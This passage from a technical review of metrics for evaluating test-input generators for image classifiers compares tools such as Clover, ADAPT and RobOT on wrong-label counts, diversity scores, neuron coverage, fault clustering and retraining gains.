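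The full outputs avoid the selection problem, but they also depend on each tool's speed. Wang and colleagues report how many seeds ADAPT and RobOT process in five minutes. If both tools kept up that pace for five hours, ADAPT tried about 1,800 seeds (900 on CIFAR-100) and RobOT tried between 3,600 and 12,300. Clover tried all 18,000 at least once. Dividing #Category by the number of seeds tried gives an estimated success rate per seed. The second figure in each cell is the average number of different wrong labels per failing seed.

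| | ADAPT | RobOT | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 80%; 2.8 | 51%; 1.6 | 97%; 1.4 |
| SVHN | 89%; 7.0 | 77%; 1.2 | 89%; 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85%; 2.8 | 79%; 1.5 | 95%; 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75%; 4.6 | 75%; 1.5 | 76%; 1.5 |

On SVHN, Clover has ten times ADAPT's #Category but the same success rate per seed. ADAPT finds the most wrong labels per failing seed on every dataset, including seven of the nine possible on SVHN. A tester who wants to know how many different wrong labels a particular image can produce would therefore choose ADAPT, even though it has the lowest #AdvLabel in every suite of 6,000. ADAPT finds more labels per failing seed because it spends much longer on each seed.

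### Adversarially trained classifiers

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four classifiers that are harder to fool. They had trained these further on images altered to cause errors (adversarial training), replacing either half or all of the images in each batch. The seeds were 10,000 test images. The table again gives #AdvLabel and #Category for suites of 6,000.

| | ADAPT | RobOT | Clover |
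|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, half altered | 1,193 / 943 | 565 / 480 | 5,595 / 5,550 |
| CIFAR-10, all altered | 1,096 / 860 | 374 / 354 | 4,560 / 4,431 |
| CIFAR-100, half altered | 1,251 / 630 | 248 / 187 | 5,213 / 4,911 |
| CIFAR-100, all altered | 973 / 547 | 168 / 134 | 4,525 / 4,245 |

The paper prints Clover's last #AdvLabel as 4,245 in one place and 4,525 in another, and only 4,525 fits the published average.

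These results are better evidence for Clover than those on the ordinary classifiers. Its scores are now below the suite size because it found failures for only 42% to 56% of the seeds. RobOT's low scores are not due to selection, since its entire output for the CIFAR-100 classifier in the last row contains only 170 seed-label pairs. The 7,075 misclassified images in that output come from just 134 seeds, about 53 images per seed. Wang and colleagues point out that RobOT can put its intermediate images at the front of the queue and keep working on them before it moves to the next original seed.

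Wang and colleagues set Clover's limit on image changes so that all three tools stayed at nearly the same average distance from the seeds, so larger changes do not explain Clover's lead. The comparison may understate that lead because it leaves out a more robust CIFAR-10 classifier, on which Clover found more than 5,000 failures in five hours while ADAPT and RobOT found none in 24 hours. They excluded this classifier because they could not tell whether the two tools needed more time or were incapable of fooling it.

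The selection rule still has a large effect on the score. One variant of Clover uses the Gini index both to guide its search and to select its images. The index is 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is here the classifier's probability for class *k* on a single image, and it is high when the probability is spread across classes. On the CIFAR-10 classifier in the first row, this variant's full output had 5,293 seed-label pairs, close to the original Clover's 5,627. But the 6,000 images with the highest Gini index contained only 283 pairs (from 240 seeds), 95% fewer than the full output.

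### Redrawn digits and targeted searches

All these measures take the seed's label as correct, so a generator can get a perfect score by changing what the image shows. Suppose a program ignores the handwriting in each of the 100 seeds and draws a clear example of each of the other nine digits. A perfect classifier would read all 900 drawings correctly, but none of its answers would match the seed's label. The program would find no true failures but get the maximum on every score: 100 for #Category, 900 for #AdvLabel, 90 class pairs and an entropy of 1.

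Real tools can produce images that no longer show the seed's class. When Riccio and Tonella had people check SINVAD's house numbers, only 9% of the valid ones still showed the seed's digit. The risk is small for Clover because it changes no pixel by more than 0.05, and according to Carlini and colleagues, it takes noise of 0.2 to make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. If a generator has no such limit, evaluators should check that its images still show the seed's class before counting labels.

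Targeted search raises #AdvLabel without changing the labels people would give. The tester aims each seed at every wrong label in turn, which takes nine searches per digit image and yields up to 900 seed-label pairs from 100 seeds. On one classifier, the diffusion-based tool HyNeA got every ImageNet image classified as its target class, although the target was always the runner-up class and so probably the easiest to reach. A tool that accepts the first error it finds will look less diverse than one that targets every wrong label, even if both could produce the same errors.

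An exhaustive search that tries every label for every seed within a fixed distance is useful for measuring how many classes lie close to each image. This count describes the classifier and could help a tester find images near many class boundaries. It is much less useful for comparing generators, because any tool given enough attempts will reach a similar count. Researchers comparing tools should therefore state whether the search was targeted and how many attempts it made for each target label.

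### Similar classes and long lists of labels

An entropy of 1 requires every label to be equally common, but classifiers make some mistakes more often than others because some classes look more alike. A "4", for example, looks more like a "9" than a "0". Suppose that "4" and "9" each make up a quarter of a classifier's wrong answers in ordinary use, and the other eight digits share the remaining half equally. A generator that reproduced these proportions would score 0.90. A generator that searched for rarer confusions until every label was equally common would score 1, even though its failures would be less like those in ordinary use.

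The classifier's own errors on unaltered test images would be a more realistic target, but a good classifier makes few of them. Vekariya and colleagues' MNIST classifier got only about 140 test images wrong, too few to estimate how often each of the 90 class pairs is confused. Rare confusions can also matter more than common ones, so matching the usual proportions isn't always right.

An even spread of labels can also hide a lack of variety in the errors. If the classifier labels every "0" as "1", every "1" as "2" and so on up to "9", which it labels as "0", equal numbers of each give an entropy of 1, though only ten of the 90 possible pairs of true class and wrong label occur. When all the seeds are fives, as in Riccio and Tonella's digit experiments, the entropy of the misclassified images cannot exceed log 9 / log 10, or 0.95, because "5" is never a wrong label for them.

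ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each seed has 999 possible wrong labels and there are 999,000 class pairs. A suite of 100 images can contain at most 100 labels, which limits its entropy to log 100 / log 1,000, or 0.67. Even 1,000 images with completely random labels would score only about 0.92, because some labels would come up several times and others never. Entropy scores for ImageNet and MNIST are therefore not comparable unless the suites are very large.

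Dividing #AdvLabel by its maximum creates a similar problem. Clover's full output reaches 17% of the maximum on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100. The maximum per seed is nine on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, but Clover finds about the same number of different wrong labels per failing seed, 1.6 and 1.5. That average is easier to compare across datasets than the percentage.

Long label lists can also inflate the count. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a classifier might assign a dozen of them to slightly blurred versions of one terrier image. #AdvLabel counts each wrong breed as a new failure, just as it would count the label "pizza". Testers could merge the breeds into one class before counting, and do the same for birds or vehicles. But they would then miss confusions within a group, some of which are serious, such as labelling a poisonous mushroom as an edible one.

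## Diversity of images and failures, and neuron coverage

Some scores compare the images with each other, sort the failures into groups, or record which parts of the classifier the images activate. A count of wrong labels does not include this information.

### How varied a set of images is

The mean pairwise LPIPS of a set of *n* images is the average LPIPS distance over every pair:

mean pairwise LPIPS = Σ(i<j) LPIPS(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

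Geometric diversity works on the whole set at once. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, borrowed it from machine learning, where it helps to pick varied training sets. They pass each image through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and collect the resulting features in a matrix V with one row per image. The score is

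G = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the feature vectors. The volume is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions, and it is zero when one vector is a linear combination of the others.

Suppose a network represents each image with three features. The table compares three sets of three images, using the squared distance between feature vectors as a simplified LPIPS.

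| | Feature vectors | Mean pairwise squared distance | Geometric diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different images | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| The third nearly repeats the first | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.99, 0, 0.14) | 1.34 | 0.02 |
| The third is a copy of the first | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) | 1.33 | 0 |

The near-copy lowers geometric diversity by 98% but the mean distance by only a third, because the two remaining pairs are still far apart. LPIPS adds up squared differences between features, so its mean over all pairs equals twice the variance of those features across the set. A hundred images in two tight, distant groups can therefore have a higher mean distance than a hundred images that all differ moderately from each other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out the same flaw in the standard deviation, another diversity score they tested.

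A set's geometric diversity score is zero if it contains a duplicate image, so testers have to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero if the set has more images than features, so larger sets need a layer of VGG-16 with more features. Each added image multiplies the score by the squared distance between its vector and the nearest linear combination of the others. This factor can be above or below 1, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. The scores also become too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the logarithm.

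One experiment tested whether geometric diversity responds to variety. It started with 20 sets of 100 images from a single class, then swapped in images from a second class, a third and so on up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation rose less steadily, and a score based on how well a compression program shrinks the set stayed near 0.99 throughout. The experiment does not show how well geometric diversity measures variety within a single class, though a generator's output might consist of a hundred altered images of the digit five.

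Neither score measures what the images show. A few patches of random static would raise both, so testers should remove invalid images before they measure diversity.

### Truncation

Truncation should make more of a generator's images valid but leave less variety among them. Merabishvili and colleagues measured both effects with Mimicry, using generative adversarial networks and this formula:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

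Here *w* is the latent vector of an image, *w̄* is the average latent vector, and ψ controls how far each vector moves toward the average. At ψ = 1, the vectors don't change. At ψ = 0.6, each vector's distance from the average shrinks by 40%, as does the distance between any two vectors.

The program then blends the latent vector with that of a rival class that the classifier already ranks high for the image. It uses a binary search to look for the smallest blend that changes the label. Automatic filters discard results that differ too much from the truncated source image. The target is 25 pairs per setting, each consisting of a source image and its misclassified version. Two assessors judged the misclassified images without knowing the setting, and settled disagreements by discussion. Merabishvili and colleagues computed the mean pairwise LPIPS only over the images that passed, so invalid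 images could not inflate it.

| MNIST setting | Accepted, of 25 | Mean pairwise LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation (ψ = 1) | 11 (44%) | 0.194 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 (48%) | 0.224 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 (64%) | 0.215 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 (56%) | 0.190 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 |
| ψ adapted to each seed | 15 (60%) | 0.252 |

When truncation went from none to ψ = 0.6, acceptance rose from 44% to 80% and LPIPS fell from 0.194 to 0.152. The same change was tested on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, acceptance rose from 52% to 68% and LPIPS fell from 0.424 to 0.383. On Fashion-MNIST, acceptance rose from 92% to 96% and LPIPS fell from 0.240 to 0.166.

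With 25 pairs per setting, these figures are rough. The 36-point rise on MNIST has a margin of error of about 25 points, and 0.6 was the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The LPIPS figures are based on even less data. Eleven images form 55 pairs and 20 images form 190, but the study's definition counts only pairs from the same class, which could leave far fewer.

The trade-off also does not always hold. Mild truncation (ψ = 0.9) gave slightly higher acceptance and higher LPIPS than no truncation. The adaptive setting, which lowers ψ step by step until a seed becomes usable, also beat no truncation on both measures, except on CIFAR-10, where it improved neither. The gains may come from keeping unusual seeds that a fixed setting would discard.

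### Coverage of a feature space

Diversity scores compare images only with each other and can't show what a set leaves out. To find the gaps, a tester has to describe the range of possible images first. DeepHyperion, which Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues published in 2021, does this with measurable features of the object, such as the boldness and orientation of a digit. It divides the range of each feature into steps, treats every combination of steps as a cell on a map, and searches for images to fill the cells. The score is

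feature-space coverage = cells containing at least one test image / cells that a valid image could occupy

With ten levels of boldness and ten of orientation, the map has at most 100 cells. Generator A's 300 misclassified images might fall into only 12 of them, which is 12% coverage. Unlike a diversity score, the map shows which kinds of digits are missing, such as thin ones that lean left.

Choosing features by hand and writing code to measure them is hard for photographs. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) instead takes the coordinates from a variational autoencoder. The paper's coverage measure, IDC, first discards images that look unlike the training data, because invalid images would inflate the score. It encodes the rest as latent vectors, drops dimensions that carry only noise, and cuts each remaining dimension into intervals.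 It then counts combinations of intervals across several dimensions at a time, usually three.

With ten dimensions and 20 intervals in each, full coverage would take at least 8,000 images. There are 120 ways to choose three dimensions and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 960,000 combinations in all, and one image covers 120 of them. IDC leaves out combinations that are too improbable under the model, which lowers the total.

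Dola's generator, CIT4DNN, divides each dimension of the latent space into intervals. It first chooses latent vectors that together cover every required combination of intervals, then decodes them into images. In a two-dimensional example with four intervals per dimension, four vectors are enough to cover every interval, while covering every pair of intervals, one from each dimension, takes 16. The tester can also confine the vectors to a thin outer shell of the latent space, which produces rare images.

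CIT4DNN reaches 100% coverage, but it chooses its images to fill exactly these combinations. Another generator with 60% coverage might still find more faults. The score also depends on the autoencoder, since one trained differently would assign the same images to different combinations. An image also counts toward coverage whether or not the classifier gets it right. Counting only the combinations that contain a true failure would show how widely the failures are spread.

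### Coverage inside the classifier

The oldest coverage scores for neural networks are computed from the neurons of the classifier under test, not from the features of the image. Three definitions are the most common.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = neurons activated above the threshold by at least one image / all neurons

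K-multisection coverage records how much of each neuron's range the images use. The tester finds the lowest and highest output of every neuron on the training images and divides that range into *k* equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = sections reached by at least one image / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and three test images produce outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7. With a threshold of 0.5, the first image is enough to count the neuron as fully covered. If the range is instead divided into five equal sections, the images cover only two of them, the first and the fourth.

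Surprise coverage, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, considers the neurons' activations together. Each test image gets a surprise value that is high when its pattern of activations is unlike those of the training images. One version estimates how likely the pattern is, given the training set, and another uses the distance to the nearest training patterns. The tester picks an upper limit, divides the range up to it into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test image, so a high score requires both familiar and strange images.

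Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore, by analogy with code coverage. An ordinary program may contain a fault on a line that runs only for one particular input, and random tests will almost never reach it. Code coverage shows that the line hasn't been run. It is useless for a neural network, because every image passes through the same code. For most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

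They illustrate the danger with a network that tells faces from cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to reveal the error, because few of them show clowns. A generator that tries to activate unusual neurons might reveal it. DeepXplore's images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random images and 33.2% higher than the same number of adversarial images.

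DeepXplore aims for both high neuron coverage and disagreements between classifiers. Pei and colleagues warn that high coverage alone may produce few errors, while searching only for disagreements may keep finding the same root cause. Later researchers often reported coverage by itself as a measure of a test set's quality, and most of the criticism concerns that use.

### How the settings change coverage

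Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured several criteria on the standard test sets. The same 10,000 MNIST images, run through the same small network, gave these results:

| LeNet-1 on MNIST | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.2 | 62% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31% |
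| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 24% |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 10 | 95% |
| K-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | 60% |

A generator's coverage therefore means little without its threshold. A threshold of 0 also makes 100% coverage too easy to reach. On another MNIST network, 800 images of a single digit were enough, so adding the other nine digits could not raise the score. K-multisection coverage grows more gradually as images are added, so it can still differ between large test sets.

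Usman and colleagues also found more encouraging results. Of 14 combinations of criterion and setting, 11 scored highest when the 800 images came from all ten digits. Ten of the 14 rose as the researchers replaced up to 10% of a clean test set with adversarial images. In another experiment, they trained a network to answer "7" whenever a white square appeared in the corner, then added images with the square to the test set, but only five of the 14 rose. Neuron coverage did not rise at any threshold.

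These comparisons make small effects look large because Usman and colleagues rescale each criterion by the difference between its largest and smallest change. A criterion that rose from 60.0% to 60.1% would look as responsive in their charts as one that rose from 20% to 80%.

### Sorting failures into faults

Whether coverage predicts faults is hard to test, because nobody can point to the faulty line in a neural network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimate the number of faults by clustering, on the assumption that similar images with similar errors fail for the same reason. Their procedure is:

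1. Collect every image the classifier gets wrong, from the training set as well as the test set.
2. Describe each image with 512 VGG-16 features, plus its true label and the wrong label.
3. Compress these 514 numbers to a few dimensions with UMAP, a program that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as noise.
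5. Discard the noise and count each remaining cluster as one fault.

Clustering the misclassified images with HDBSCAN gave between 85 and 187 clusters, each counted as one fault, across six pairings of classifier and dataset. Classifiers with more misclassified images did not necessarily have more faults. For example, a weak MNIST classifier had 11,296 misclassified images and 137 clusters, while a CIFAR-10 classifier had 2,880 and 187. HDBSCAN labelled between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that this may lose rare faults, so the number of clusters is a low estimate of the number of faults.

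To test the clusters, they retrained two CIFAR-10 classifiers separately for each of the ten largest clusters, using the original training data plus 85% of that cluster's images. On average, the retrained classifiers got 67% and 69% of the cluster's held-out images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Before retraining, all these figures were zero by definition.

This is good evidence that a cluster's images have something in common, but weaker evidence that each cluster is a separate fault, because retraining also fixed more than a quarter of the images in other clusters. Some of those fixes may be chance, since any retraining changes which borderline images a classifier gets wrong. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how many. The clustering also uses the wrong and true labels, so extra images of cats mistaken for dogs might help with all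 such cats, whatever the cause of each mistake.

The number of clusters depends on settings that the tester chooses. HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size, and UMAP requires the number of neighbours to consider and a limit on how tightly points may be packed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations for each classifier and dataset, and kept the one whose clusters scored best for compactness and separation. They also looked at heat maps of the features within the clusters. Even compact, well-separated clusters need not match the causes of the errors.

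The fault count can depend heavily on the clustering settings, as the invented generators show. Suppose the ten images from each of A's 30 failing seeds are so alike that the clustering always keeps them together. With a minimum cluster size of 10, A could have 30 clusters, while B's 120 images could form at most 12. With a minimum of 11, each of A's clusters needs images from at least two seeds, so A can have at most 15. If the clustering also groups all images that fail in a similar way, A might have only one or two faults and rank below B. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered ordinary dataset images, which rarely include sets of near-copies. For a generator's output, testers should cluster one image per seed, or at least report the count over a range of settings.

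### Diversity and coverage as predictors of faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used these estimates to compare geometric diversity with seven coverage criteria. For each of the six pairings, they drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of faults in a test set.

| | Significant positive correlations |
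|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 of 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| All seven coverage criteria together | 18 of 210 |

Of the 210 results for coverage, 18 were positive and significant. About five would be by chance, so this is only weak evidence of a positive correlation. More diverse test sets did not generally have higher coverage either, with a significant positive correlation in only 13 of 175 cases.

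Geometric diversity is clearly the best predictor of those compared, but it is still weak. For the two MNIST classifiers, the Fashion-MNIST classifier and one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, its correlations with the number of faults lie between 0.25 and 0.39, which accounts for 6% to 15% of the variation in rank. These 20 correlations are also strangely similar. With 60 test sets each, estimates of a correlation near 0.31 should vary by about 0.12, but these vary by only about 0.04. An independent replication would be worthwhile.

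The comparison may also favour diversity because the clusters and the diversity score both come from VGG-16 features. A test set that is spread out in those features will tend to cover more clusters, whatever causes the errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined a version of this problem by clustering the entire test sets of two classifiers, including correctly classified images. They found that test sets covering more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This makes the shared features a less likely explanation, though a fault count that did not rely on VGG-16 would be more convincing.

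Their results can be reconciled with those of Usman and colleagues. Adversarial changes can push neuron activations beyond their usual range, which several coverage criteria measure, but an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong may produce normal activations. Coverage can therefore detect an unusual kind of image without measuring how many faults a test set reveals.

### More evidence against neuron coverage

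Rewarding neuron coverage can make a generator's output worse. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term to existing attacks that pushed them towards higher coverage. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the classifier to predict a less even spread of labels. This is more direct evidence about generators than any correlation between random test sets, because the researchers changed the coverage deliberately.

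Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage with robustness across 100 classifiers. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and produced the other 75 by attacking each of these with three methods and retraining it separately on the results of each attack. They measured eight coverage criteria on the standard test set, along with robustness. One robustness measure, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change an attacker needs to alter the label.

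Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only criterion with a positive correlation counts neurons pushed above their highest output in training, and that correlation was also weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. When retraining increased coverage, robustness did not improve.

The first of these results is weak evidence about generators, because every classifier was tested on the same images. The differences in coverage therefore came from the classifiers, not from better or worse tests. The study shows that coverage is a poor way to judge a classifier's robustness, but it leaves open whether a test set with higher coverage is better for a given classifier. The comparison by Aghababaeyan and colleagues addresses that question more directly, and its result is also unfavourable to coverage.

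In a 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues write that coverage-guided testing assumes that greater coverage gives a better chance of finding errors. They list the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Two 2026 studies examine variety in the images instead. Merabishvili and colleagues show that a setting that changes diversity can also change how many images people accept, so studies need to report both. Chen and colleagues use a generative model to alter single features and see which ones affect the classifier, which gives testers a possible cause for each failure.

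Neuron coverage can still guide a search, much as Pei and colleagues used it. A program can keep an image because it activates neurons that earlier images did not, then judge the final output by other means. But there is too little evidence to support using neuron coverage as a score for comparing generators.

### Directed search or diversity?

The failure of coverage doesn't prove that diversity should replace it. In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who are not the team behind Clover, argue that testers should stop pursuing diversity and search for misclassifications directly. They say diversity makes sense for ordinary software because a large program can fail in many unforeseen ways and places. In their view, a classifier is simpler because it consists of a few repeated numerical operations, and the tester knows exactly what a failure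 looks like, which is a wrong label with a higher output than the right one.

Software testers already treat such cases differently. Someone hunting for one specific type of bug steers the inputs towards it and does not try to run every part of the program. For a classifier, Wang and colleagues steer by the margin score

margin = max(j≠i) (fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′))

where *i* is the correct label, *x′* is the altered image and *f* is the network's raw output for each class. The margin is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. A second score uses the training loss. For tiny pixel changes, they estimate both from the gradient at the original image, which saves running the network on every candidate. Combining the direct and estimated versions gives six scores in total.

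Their main experiment takes each image in a test set through five rounds. Each round generates many altered versions of the image and keeps the one that a given score ranks highest. The table shows the accuracy left after ordinary changes such as rotation, blur and altered brightness. The rival scores, from an earlier diversity-based method, rank highest the version whose activations differ most from the original's, either in a middle layer or in the output layer.

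| Remaining accuracy | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, margin score | 3.10% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100, middle layer | 7.33% | 0.92% | 0.77% |
| CIFAR-100, output layer | 4.77% | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| MNIST, margin score | 8.65% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, middle layer | 29.37% | 9.81% | 8.43% |
| MNIST, output layer | 18.53% | 2.39% | 1.57% |

For MNIST, the correct label is the classifier's own answer on the original image. The gap between gradient-based and diversity scores was wider when the experiment allowed only tiny pixel changes. On CIFAR-100, the gradient-based scores were close to ten times as effective after the third round as the diversity scores, which found hardly any failures.

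In the first round, no score can do better than the margin score at finding misclassified versions. The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so picking the candidate with the highest margin always finds a misclassified version if there is one. The table shows how much worse the diversity scores are at this task, but not whether they are better at another one.

The rival scores also don't measure the diversity of a test set, because they compare each altered image only with its own original, and many images could differ from their originals in the same way. Geometric diversity and pairwise LPIPS do compare the test images with each other, but the experiment used neither. Wang and colleagues count misclassified images without sorting them by fault.

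Aghababaeyan and colleagues had argued the opposite two years earlier. If many failures share a cause, the hundredth adds almost no information to the first, but it still takes time to generate and money to label. They found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified images in a test set and either diversity or coverage. They take this to mean that repeated failures obscure any relationship, although it could also mean that diversity doesn't help.

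Wang and colleagues concede that diversity matters for problems of fairness and bias, because tests drawn from one group of people cannot show that a classifier treats another group worse. The same reasoning seems to apply outside fairness. If a classifier fails on both dark images and tilted ones, a search that finds only the failures on dark images would miss the problem with tilted ones.

Their own experiment partly avoids this danger by starting from every test image, so the failures come from thousands of different seeds. But a generator can make many seeds fail, or have a high per-seed success rate, without finding many faults.

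### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would need known faults, so researchers could train a classifier with, say, ten planted weaknesses, using the white-square trick of Usman and colleagues and similar marks or shortcuts. A directed generator and a diversity-guided one would then get the same seeds, permitted changes and computing time. People would remove images that are no longer valid or no longer match their label, and each generator's score would be the number of planted weaknesses that its remaining images expose. If the directed generator found as many weaknesses as the diversity-guided one, the extra effort spent on diversity would not have helped. If it found thousands of images but only three weaknesses, the objection about repeated failures would be right.

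Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers would also need to sort ordinary failures by cause. Chen and colleagues' method could help by changing one channel of a generative model's internal settings at a time, measuring the effect on the classifier's output, and using a vision-language model to name the feature that changed. If two failures both disappear when the lighting returns to normal, they probably have the same cause, even if their wrong labels differ. The method doesn't separate features perfectly, since changing the glasses in a portrait may also slightly alter the eyebrows.

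Researchers could also test the clusters by retraining the classifier on one cluster of failures and seeing which other failures disappear. They would compare the result with a second classifier retrained on the original data alone. Clusters that always disappear together should count as one fault. This test would not rely on VGG-16, the network that also supplies the diversity score.

The two approaches may suit different steps. A margin score is hard to improve on for finding a failure near a given seed, while a diversity score can help decide which seeds to try next and which failures to show an engineer. A fair trial should therefore include a third generator that uses a margin score to search from each seed and a diversity score to choose the seeds.

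## Accuracy gains after fine-tuning

If a generator exposes real weaknesses, training the classifier on its images should reduce them. Many researchers therefore retrain the classifier and report how much its accuracy rises. This score is close to what a developer ultimately wants, but it depends heavily on how the researchers retrain the classifier and which images they test it on.

### From seeds to a retrained classifier

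Fine-tuning means training an existing classifier further, usually with small adjustments to its weights. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Run the generator on seeds from the training set.
2. Give each misclassified image its expected label.
3. Mix these images with the original training data, so that the classifier doesn't forget ordinary images.
4. Fine-tune the classifier for a fixed number of epochs, which are passes through the whole mixed set.
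5. Measure the accuracy of the old and the new classifier on the same evaluation set.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes a generator called ARGUS and an experiment that adds 100 ARGUS images per class to the training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 20 per class to that of ImageNet. The experiment then fine-tunes each classifier for ten epochs and measures its accuracy on the test set.

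For any evaluation set E, the retraining gain is

gain on E = accuracy on E after fine-tuning − accuracy on E before

A rise from 5% to 65% is a gain of 60 percentage points.

E should not contain the images from step 3. In ordinary software testing, programmers rerun a failed test after they repair the program, and a pass is good evidence that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues, who built Clover, point out that this reasoning does not apply to a neural network, because retraining uses the failed images and their labels. A large network can memorise labels, even wrong ones, so it could score 100% on those images and still fail on a slightly different version of each.

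### Three evaluation sets

The evaluation set E can be made of images from the same generator, using seeds not used in training. A gain on this set shows that the classifier can handle new images with the same kind of alteration. These gains can't be used to rank generators fairly, because each generator has a different evaluation set. For example, a generator that only darkens images can get a high score even if the classifier learns to handle only dark images.

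This gain also tends to look large. If every held-out image is one the old classifier got wrong, accuracy starts at zero and cannot fall. As with the clusters of failures described earlier, researchers need to compare the fine-tuned classifier with a second one fine-tuned on the original data alone.

Generators can be compared by testing each fine-tuned classifier on the same set of images, made by methods other than the generators themselves. The result still depends on which methods produced the set. If it contains only tiny pixel changes, a generator that improves the classifier's accuracy on foggy images will get little credit for it.

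The third choice is the clean test set, which shows whether fine-tuning helped or harmed ordinary performance. Gains here are usually small, since the classifier already gets most of these images right and few of them show rare situations. An early experiment in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016) fine-tuned the GoogLeNet classifier on a mix of 250,000 altered images and 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Afterwards, its error on unaltered validation images was 30.552%. The paper gives the improvement as 0.000207% per added image. Over 250,000 images, that comes to about 52 percentage points, which would put the error before fine-tuning at about 82%. This can't be right for a classifier already trained on ImageNet, so it is safer to report accuracy before and after fine-tuning than a gain per image.

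Real images from other sources may be a better test for ordinary use than any of the three. *Fast and Useful* (2026), a study of generated training data, evaluates its classifiers on four sets of such images, including newly gathered photographs and sketches.

### FuzzInsight and shared seeds

Vekariya and colleagues used their fuzzing framework, FuzzInsight, for one of the largest retraining studies. They combined seven coverage criteria with three seed-selection methods on four datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. The datasets were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They retrained each classifier on the misclassified images from one criterion and tested it on images from the others. They left out the original training data, which is usually included in retraining.

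| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.66% | 89.44% | 86.78 |
| SVHN | 7.12% | 68.63% | 61.51 |
| GTSRB | 1.13% | 77.94% | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.39% | 85.44% | 85.05 |
| Mean | 2.82% | 80.36% | 77.53 |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.37 points on average. The largest loss was on GTSRB, where the paper reports a drop of up to 3.1 points in one place and up to 2.35 in another. The choice of coverage criterion had little effect on the gains.

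These gains are large, but the training and evaluation images share seeds. Every fuzzing run started from the same images and applied the same kinds of alteration, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. The coverage criterion only decided which unsuccessful images the fuzzer kept for further alteration. On CIFAR-100, the best seed-selection strategy found failures for 99.4% of the seeds, so two runs that both reach this figure must have at least 98.8% of the seeds in common. A held-out image is therefore usually a differently altered version of a photograph used in training. The gain of 77.53 points shows that the classifier can recognise these photographs under new alterations, which is much easier than recognising altered photographs it has never seen. The overlap could also explain why the criteria scored so similarly.

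The clean test has a related problem. All the seeds came from the clean test set, so retraining used altered copies of images from that set, with the correct labels. Vekariya and colleagues treat the set as independent because retraining did not use the unaltered images.

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by about 3.6 points with some criteria, and memorizing the seeds can't fully account for that. The seeds were the 7,400 test images that the classifier already got right, so at least 360 of the other 2,600 must have changed from wrong to right. However, retraining normally also turns some right answers wrong, and fine-tuning on copies of the seeds would hide those losses. The seeds also gave the classifier 7,400 photographs beyond its original 40,000 training images, and this extra data might have helped with the remaining test images even without any alterations.

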